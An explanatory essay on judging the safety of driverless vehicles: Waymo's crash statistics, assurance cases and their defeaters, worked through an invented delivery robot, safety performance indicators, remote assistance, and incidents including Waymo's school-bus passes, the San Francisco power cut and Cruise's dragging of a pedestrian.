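The percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. A reduction of 841 injury crashes, or 82%, implies that the baseline predicted about 1,026 and that 185 occurred. If the baseline is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction, allowing only for chance, is roughly 79% to 84%. Serious crashes are much rarer. In the previous release, which covered about 221 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer of them, a 94% reduction. That implies three crashes where the baseline predicted 50, with a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 99% for the reduction. Even at the lower end of that interval, the baseline would have to overstate human drivers' serious crashes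 more than fivefold to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

Waymo calculated these results itself, although it reports its crashes to a federal regulator. Waymo (2025) notes that the regulator changed its reporting rules in June 2025, which could affect comparisons of minor crashes over time. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four markets. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police, but its crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The margin may be smaller partly because the study included minor crashes and older software.

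Members of the IFIP working group on dependability doubt the conclusions that enthusiasts draw from such figures. In his 2026 talk, Steiner presented their response to a *New York Times* article in which a neurosurgeon called Waymo's results a public health breakthrough. They objected that an unknown number of remote staff assist the cars, that the cars drive slowly in very favourable conditions, and that 100 million miles is probably not enough. They would rather know how many unusual situations the cars met and how the cars responded.

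The objection about remote assistance is strongest against the claim that the cars drive themselves. It does not change the number of people hurt, and a system's dependability is judged by the service it delivers. But the record describes the cars and their remote staff together, so it would not carry over to a fleet with ten times as many cars and the same number of staff.

The comparison with human driving on surface streets only partly answers the objection about easy conditions. It leaves out the motorways where people drive fastest, but Waymo still chooses which streets to serve, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars use only urban roads it has already mapped. The results are weak evidence about other places, as Austin's figures suggest. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles,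 Part I* that Waymo was serving the public in ten US cities by early 2026, twice as many as the comparison covers.

The 270 million miles are enough to judge injuries in the five cities but not deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three deaths in that distance at the 2024 national rate. Even zero deaths would barely show that the cars were no worse than average. At an assumed 15 mph, 270 million miles is 18 million hours, well short of the 30 million failure-free hours that the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ requires. The miles also span many software versions, so they are strong evidence of how the fleet has performed but weaker evidence of how Waymo's next version will perform.

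Of the things the working group wanted to know about, unusual situations are the hardest to assess from crash counts. Suppose that human drivers would have injured 200 pedestrians over the same distance, and that one in 500 of those pedestrians would have been a wheelchair user. The expected number of injured wheelchair users is then 0.4. If the robotaxis were twice as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, there would still be a 45% chance that the record contained no such injury, and it could still show a 93% reduction in injuries to pedestrians overall.

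## Build the assurance case and look for what defeats it

A fleet's road record, a proof about its guard and a list of its hazards each support part of a safety claim. An assurance case explains how they fit together and why they justify accepting the claim. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

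Two notations are in common use. Claims-Arguments-Evidence has one symbol for each of the three. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions", and adds symbols for assumptions, context and the strategy for splitting a goal into smaller ones.

Suppose that a delivery robot carries shopping along 900 metres of pavement at 1.5 m/s. Learned software steers it, and a guard without learning stops it when a lidar reports somebody within three metres ahead. The case gives the learned software no credit, so it depends entirely on the guard. All the figures are invented:

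| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On this route, by day and without snow, the robot strikes at most one in 10,000 of the people who get in its way | The four claims below |
| Hazards | The robot can strike a pedestrian only by driving forwards into them | Hazard analysis |
| Guard | If the lidar reports a person three metres ahead, the robot stops before it touches them | Mathematical proof |
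| Lidar | The lidar correctly reports at least 9,999 in 10,000 of the people in view three metres ahead | 30,000 test encounters without an error |
| Link | Everyone who gets in the robot's way is in view from at least three metres | Survey of the route |

The proof depends on a short calculation. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it stops in 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 metres in that time. Together they cover 2.85 metres, just under three.

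The last row links the proof to the tests. The proof covers only people the lidar reports, and the tests cover only people in view three metres ahead, so neither applies if somebody first appears one metre ahead.

### Four methods

A developer could write this case without help, but several groups offer guidance on what to include:

| Method | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | A vehicle driving without human supervision | A long list of topics that the case must consider |
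| SACE | A whole autonomous system, during development | Eight stages of work with template arguments |
| AMLAS | One learned component | Six stages of work with template arguments |
| Assurance 2.0 | Any assurance case | Rules for reasoning and for seeking out objections |

UL 4600 is an American standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020. Its third edition, from March 2023, has 291 pages. Much of it consists of prompts, which range from "mandatory" to "recommended". Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives the examples of lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on new black tarmac. Developers may skip prompts irrelevant to their vehicle.

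However, developers cannot deal with a problem just by excluding it from the operational design domain. UL (2023) gives the example of a car that does not operate in snow. Its developer still has to argue that the car can stop if snow falls unexpectedly during a journey, and that such snowfall will be rare enough for the occasional stop in a traffic lane to be an acceptable risk. The delivery robot's top claim also excludes snow, so its developer would need to make a similar argument.

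The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. It also leaves out the safety of remote operation where that depends on the person in control, a considerable omission for fleets that rely on remote staff.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), splits the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating conditions and that it stays safe if it ends up outside them. Several of its examples feature a robot that delivers packages in an office. The developer has to record what the office's walls and doors are made of, because lidar cannot detect some translucent materials. The pavement robot's developer would have to do the same for glass bus shelters. SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, and its activities end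 when the system enters service.

AMLAS, also from York, would be useful if the robot relied on a learned detector instead of a lidar. Its stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) refine the requirement "identify pedestrians in their correct position" into a rule that the box the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. A detector that draws no boxes would satisfy that rule, so the developer needs another one about missed pedestrians.

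The deployment stage deals with differences between the laboratory and the vehicle. In an example from *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a road-sign detector has to run on a small computer whose software stores the network's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

AMLAS assumes that somebody has already derived the right requirements for the component from those of the whole system, a step covered by SACE or an automotive standard. It also concentrates on components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to those that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the process as largely manual and the evidence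 as expensive to produce.

Assurance 2.0 is stricter about reasoning than the other three. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. An argument that works through a list of hazards therefore needs a "side claim" that the list is complete. The "Hazards" row in the robot's case serves this purpose. They also want general reasoning, such as the statistics used to derive a failure rate from tests without failures, written up separately as a "theory" that experts can review once and developers can reuse in many cases. The developer must also search for defeaters and record the outcome for each one.

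### Two defeaters for the delivery robot

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

The robot's test report is a good place to start. "Passed 30,000 tests" would be too loose a description of it, because even a poor lidar will eventually pass 30,000 tests if nobody counts the failures in between. The case has to state that the 30,000 encounters were consecutive and that there were no other errors. Bloomfield and Rushby then recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

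[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where e is the evidence and c the claim. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

If the lidar makes one error in 100,000 encounters, the claim is true and the chance of 30,000 clean tests is 74%. If it makes one error in 1,000 encounters with people on foot, the claim is false and the chance is practically zero, so the measure is almost exactly 1. But suppose that the claim is false because the lidar misjudges wheelchair users, and that everybody in the tests was on foot. The chance of a clean result is then 74% again, and the measure is 0. The same 30,000 tests are excellent evidence about walkers and worthless evidence about wheelchair users. (Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements of "high" or "low" to exact figures here.)

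The developer now runs tests with wheelchair users and finds that the robot brakes too late. The lidar scans a single flat plane 40 centimetres above the pavement, so it detects a person's shins but not their feet, which stick out 30 centimetres further forward. When the guard starts to brake, the feet are only 2.7 metres away, and the robot needs 2.85 metres to stop. If one in 500 people in the robot's way uses a wheelchair, the robot could strike up to 20 times as many people as the top claim allows, so what began as a doubt about the tests is now evidence against the claim.

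The developer can repair this by making the guard react at 3.5 metres. The new distance affects most of the case, because the proof, the lidar tests and the survey of the route all used three metres.

Somebody repeats the survey and finds the second defeater, a garden gate in a tall hedge halfway along the route. People walk out of it one metre in front of the robot, which rebuts the linking claim. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s near the gate, it and a person walking towards it need 0.98 metres between them, so slowing down is just enough. If people can appear 30 centimetres ahead, no speed is low enough, because a walker covers that distance before the brakes respond. The developer then has to move the route or withdraw the claim for that stretch of pavement.

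Some doubts will remain, for example that a runner coming straight at the robot at 4 m/s would need nearly six metres. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer may leave such a doubt unrepaired only after examining it and deciding, with reasons, that it does not change the conclusion. Here the reason might be that runners on this route are rare and go round obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when the developer has dealt with every known doubt and no credible remaining doubt would overturn the conclusion. Nobody can prove that the search for doubts was complete, so whether a case meets this test is a matter of judgement.

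*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests separately considering doubts that arise from changes outside the developer's control. For the robot, such a change might be a new school at the end of the street.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had failed to deal with the danger of fuel leaking onto a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and had treated the case largely as paperwork to document that belief.

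Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe, as in hazard analysis. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among four published criticisms. The others are that there is too little guidance on constructing a good argument, that safety cases depend on a suitable regulatory culture, and that they handle uncertainty badly.

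Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a danger and designed the search for defeaters partly to counter it. They also suggest that a second team write a "countercase" to try to show that the system is not safe. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. This answers much of Leveson's objection in principle, because it gives somebody the task she describes. But in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby still listed countercases among the ideas they had not yet evaluated in use.

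Defenders also point to independent assessment, which UL 4600 requires, but the protection it gives depends on the assessor. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, and may work for the developer. Such an audit could easily approve the robot's original case, in which every claim had evidence attached. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, encourages companies to use an outside body. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had not done its job properly. Bloomfield and Rushby think well of competent outside reviewers but note that they usually arrive late and review the case only occasionally.

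### Putting a number on the whole case

Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident an assessor should be in the top claim, given their confidence in each piece of evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such schemes by varying the inventors' own examples, and found that every scheme could produce implausible results. They also observed that inventors seldom test their schemes in experiments or against historical cases, and usually present only an example in which the answer looks reasonable.

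Bloomfield and Rushby respond by having an assessor first decide whether the argument is sound, and only then combine the confidence figures with simple arithmetic. If every step is deductive and the lower claims are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidences. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. For the robot, with 95% confidence in each of the four lower claims, multiplying gives 81% and the more cautious method gives 80%.

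This is sound but quickly becomes discouraging. For a case with 20 such claims, multiplying the confidences would give 36%, while adding the doubts would give 100% and leave no confidence. The inputs also vary in quality. The 95% for the lidar comes from 30,000 tests, but the 95% for the completeness of the hazard analysis is somebody's opinion. A number for the whole case is therefore more useful for finding its weakest claim than for deciding whether to deploy the robot.

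### Whether assurance cases reduce accidents

There is very little evidence on whether assurance cases reduce accidents. A convincing study would compare accident rates with and without them while everything else stayed the same, but industries rarely change one thing at a time. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms and also gave the industry a new safety regulator, so any later improvement could be due to either.

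Most of the existing evidence shows that engineers can use the methods. Paterson and colleagues report applying AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. They are still studying whether AMLAS produces clear safety cases, and even a positive result would not show that it prevents accidents.

The better argument for assurance cases is that they help with design. Faron (2026), in *Safety Enhancement of AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicle Architectures via Assurance Case Design Analysis*, wrote one for a car from a student engineering competition. The car's learned perception had no protection against its own errors, and the case helped to identify where the car could fail. Faron then designed a separate safety layer that uses no machine learning, modelled on Perception Simplex, and wrote a second case for the new design. This is a single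 project on a competition car, but finding a weakness while the design can still change is a benefit, even if nobody can measure how many accidents it prevents.

### What developers publish and what regulators require

Most of the safety cases that vehicle developers have published are outlines. Uber's self-driving division released a framework in July 2019 whose top claim was that its vehicles were safe enough to be on public roads. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published one in 2021, and Waymo described its approach in 2023. Such documents list the claims a company intends to support and the kinds of evidence it will use. They leave out the objections the company considered and most of the evidence, so an outsider cannot challenge them in the way shown for the robot's case on the previous pages. A developer can follow UL 4600 and still keep the whole case confidential.

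Researchers have been more open. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Borg and colleagues, presents a safety case for the learned part of the pedestrian emergency brake mentioned above. They followed AMLAS, which calls for 34 items of evidence. Their system is a research demonstrator evaluated in simulation, so the case is a good model of what to disclose but does not show how a robotaxi company would argue.

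Safety cases are an established legal requirement in some other industries, including nuclear power and air traffic control. For road vehicles the position in late 2026 is uneven:

- The functional safety standard ISO 26262 makes a safety case mandatory, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes, but it is an industry standard and covers only malfunctions.
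- The global rules for automated driving that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to present a safety case.
- The EU's rules have authorities assess the manufacturer's "safety concept" and audit its safety management, which covers much of the same ground under another name.
- Britain's code of practice for trials asks developers to prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version, but the code is not itself law.
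- The United States has no general federal requirement, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. California proposed in 2025 to require safety cases from companies seeking permits for driverless vehicles.

The National Academies committee would like manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It also points out that the US aviation regulator normally gets involved early in development, while the road safety regulator tends to get involved near the end. By then, a mistake such as mounting the robot's lidar at the wrong height is much more expensive to correct.

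## Check that the claim still holds in service

A developer finishes an assurance case before the vehicle has encountered most of the people, weather and roadworks it will encounter in service. Some of the assumptions in the case will turn out to be wrong, and others will become wrong as the city changes. It is better to measure the assumptions directly than to wait for crash counts to reveal the errors, because serious crashes are rare and each one means that somebody has already been hurt.

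### Safety performance indicators

The safety-case standard UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each indicator pairs a measured quantity with a threshold, and if the quantity crosses the threshold, a specific claim in the safety case is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) contrasts this with measures such as how smoothly a car corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a measurement such as "this camera misses 1% of pedestrians" becomes an indicator only after someone has worked out how many misses the rest of the car can make up for.

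Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected emergency stops. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone.

Take the assumption that a robotaxi's training images covered every kind of road user in the city. The car cannot count the people it has failed to recognise. But someone whom the detector has labelled as street furniture may reveal the mistake by moving. The figures here are invented, for a fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day:

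| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The training images covered every kind of road user in the city |
| Indicator | Objects at crossings that the car labelled as fixed but that then moved at walking pace |
| Normal level | 1.4 a week across the fleet, mostly bins in the wind and cones that workers have picked up |
| Threshold | Five in a week |
| Response | Review the recordings, slow the cars near crossings, then retrain the detector and correct the safety case |

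The count would reach five by chance in only about one week in 70. Suppose that the detector mislabels every wheelchair user. If each car makes two turns an hour across an occupied crossing, and one turn in 500 involves a wheelchair user, the fleet meets four wheelchair users a day. If half of them start to move while in view of a car, the count reaches five in a little over two days. By then the cars have met about nine wheelchair users. Even if the cars gave way to none of them, and one such failure in 100 is fatal, there would be a 9% chance that somebody had died. A developer who relied on a death to reveal the fault would wait 25 days on average.

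Reviewers can also tell from the recordings which claim has failed, because they can see the wheelchairs. Ratiu and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses, from reducing speed to excluding certain streets and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

An indicator can apply to one car or to all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a rule that a car keeps one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often breaks the rule, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. For rare events, only the fleet's total is informative. If the safety case allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not show that the claim is false.

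Staying below the threshold does not prove the claim either. A wheelchair user who waits for the car to pass never moves, so this indicator misses them. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators too: if a car hurts somebody and no lower-level indicator warned of it, the set has a gap. They also acknowledge that a warning may come too late, and a larger fleet leaves less time to respond.

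### The people behind a driverless car

The remote agents who assist robotaxis also need such monitoring. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question, an agent answers, usually within seconds, and the software determines whether to use the answer. Agents might check whether a passenger has left a mess or suggest a path around an obstacle.

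Remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance, is much less common. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), based on replies from seven companies, says that Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

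The companies that disclosed average delays reported roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds in each direction. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in 300 milliseconds, which matters a great deal to someone steering it remotely. Delay matters less when a remote agent only gives advice, because the car keeps driving itself and can discard an outdated suggestion. The wait for a free agent can be much longer than the delay on the link.

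If the link fails, the car receives no answer, which is a silent failure and fairly easy to plan for. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's driverless lorries would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Wrong advice is an erratic failure and harder to handle. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do so when its sensors contradict the advice, for example by detecting a cyclist on the suggested path. It is much less able to do so when it asked for help because its sensor data were inconclusive.

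### Waymo and the school buses

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

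The immediate fault was the agent's wrong answer, which broke the assumption that a person can reliably settle what the car cannot. Nothing checked the answer before the car acted on it. The car could have waited until the arms folded or a second agent agreed. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its agents in the Philippines. The agent's location makes the lack of a licence an unlikely explanation.

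Other cases had different causes. In Atlanta in September 2025, a car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. The fault was in how the car handled a bus whose signals it could not see.

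Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, and that Waymo had refused the district's request to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. A month later, the car that received the wrong answer passed the stopped school bus.

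The first fix was therefore inadequate, and it is still unclear whether later ones have worked. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the known incidents had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and Waymo is cited only if somebody records the violation.

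Waymo also says that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and Austin's human drivers used to commit over 10,000 school bus violations a year. Nobody outside the company can check the comparison without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

Illegally passing a school bus would make a good leading indicator, because the rule is clear and a violation usually hurts nobody. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses provided the public count of violations. If Waymo and the district had agreed in advance on a threshold for violations and a response to crossing it, such as keeping the cars away from bus routes at school times, they would have had less to disagree about in November.

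### Releasing an update

Companies publish little about how they release software. A careful release would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers work out which claims in the safety case the change affects.
2. They rerun the earlier tests and add recorded and simulated versions of the incident.
3. They test related behaviour. A fix for school buses could change how the car treats a stopped fire engine or a city bus.
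4. They install the new version on a few cars and monitor its indicators separately.
5. They extend it to the fleet in stages and keep the old version ready to restore.

UL 4600 supports parts of this by requiring developers to record which version each measurement came from and to consider whether an update calls for new indicators. The first step is hardest after retraining a detector, because retraining can affect every claim about what the detector recognises. IFIP WG 10.4 wants assurance cases to stay valid as systems change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework for this that combines proofs made during design with monitoring in service and updates to the argument.

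Releasing an update in stages limits how many cars share a new fault. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous error for every 1,000 days a car drives. If the update is installed on 3,000 cars at once, the fault causes about 21 errors in the first week.

| Cars that get the update first | Expected errors in a week | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 19% |
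| 300 | 2.1 | 88% |
| 3,000 | 21 | Almost certain |

A very small trial would probably miss the fault, so the developer needs a middle stage before full release. The trial also has to include the right conditions. A week in July, when most schools are closed, would reveal little about how the vehicles behave around school buses. A major advantage of sharing a software version is that a correct fix can reach the whole fleet within days.

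### The San Francisco power cut

An outside event can also make many cars fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

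The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, citing Waymo's data. SFCTA describes over 1,500 stalled cars, but that may be too high, since one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars in all its cities.

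CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network also failed, so some cars lost contact altogether. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Either way, this was a common-cause failure, because the power cut made the cars need help and also reduced the help available.

The assumption that cars need help at different times failed. If each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others, 30 agents are busy on average and 70 will almost always be enough. If a power cut makes one car in ten need help at once, the company needs 300 agents. Hiring for that peak would be expensive, and would not help when the link is down. The cars lacked a way to clear the junction when no answer came. Limiting the load would also have helped. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says that it reduces the number of cars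 available when its remote staff are too busy.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively". This should reduce congestion, but the cars now rely less on human checks, so the claim that they handle dark lights correctly needs stronger support. The 7,000 crossings provide only a little support, because the figure counts only successes and agents confirmed an unknown number of them. Even 7,000 independent crossings without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 2,300.

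The trouble extended beyond power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

Unlike the cars that caused trouble by staying still at the dark junctions, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did its worst harm by moving. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and so tried to leave the traffic lane.

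Pulling over is a standard minimal risk manoeuvre, and the car carried it out as designed. The fault was in the software that classified the collision, and the assumption that a car is safer out of the lane than in it did not hold. Cruise had no adequate check that nobody was under or against the car before it moved. The simplest protection is to keep the car still after any collision with a person until somebody has checked, although the car will then sometimes block a road unnecessarily.

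Minor bumps are much more common than serious crashes. Engineers could have counted how often the software misjudged where the car had been hit, and this leading indicator might have exposed the weakness. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and that the company eventually ceased operations.

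### What companies have to report

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million. The federal order that required those reports remains the main national source of information about crashes of automated cars. In March 2026 Zoox was reporting under the order's third amended version and said its reports would include any part remote staff had played in a reportable crash. The order covers only crashes, so companies need not report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anybody or blocks an ambulance.

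The largest gap is in data on remote assistance. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests means little, because the car resolves most of them before an agent answers. That is a fair point about requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too. These figures matter for dependability because two fleets with the same crash rate would cope very differently with a lost link if one needed help every ten miles and the other every 10,000.

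State rules fill only part of the gap. Steiner points out that some states that allow driverless cars do not collect such data, and that California's data do not show how often remote staff help or which situations leave cars stuck. In a filing by SFMTA, San Francisco's agencies told the state regulator that their own records could not fully show how the stalled cars had affected emergency services.

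Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance, and he has asked NHTSA to investigate it. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards, published in July, meant to stop robotaxis blocking emergency crews. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (Albeu, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's motorways in November, after its cars had entered stretches closed for roadworks. Waymo had recalled cars in June over a similar fault.

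### Machines that get in each other's way

Pictures from the San Francisco power cut show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre, observes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Every car could be obeying its own safety rules by waiting and hitting nobody, even though together they block a street.

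IFIP WG 10.4 plans to study such interacting systems in the 2030s. Steiner lists the effect of losing whole fleets at once as a long-term challenge, which will matter more when a city depends on these fleets to make deliveries or take patients to hospital.

When several companies operate automated vehicles, each company's assurance case also depends on the others' software. If four cars from different fleets met at a dark junction, each programmed to give way to a vehicle that hesitates, none would move. An update to one fleet could create that deadlock even if the other three had not changed. The working group wants new acceptance criteria and new ways of building assurance cases for such systems, but has not yet said what they should be. A useful indicator might be how many minutes automated vehicles spend blocking one another, but competing companies would have to share their records to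 measure it.
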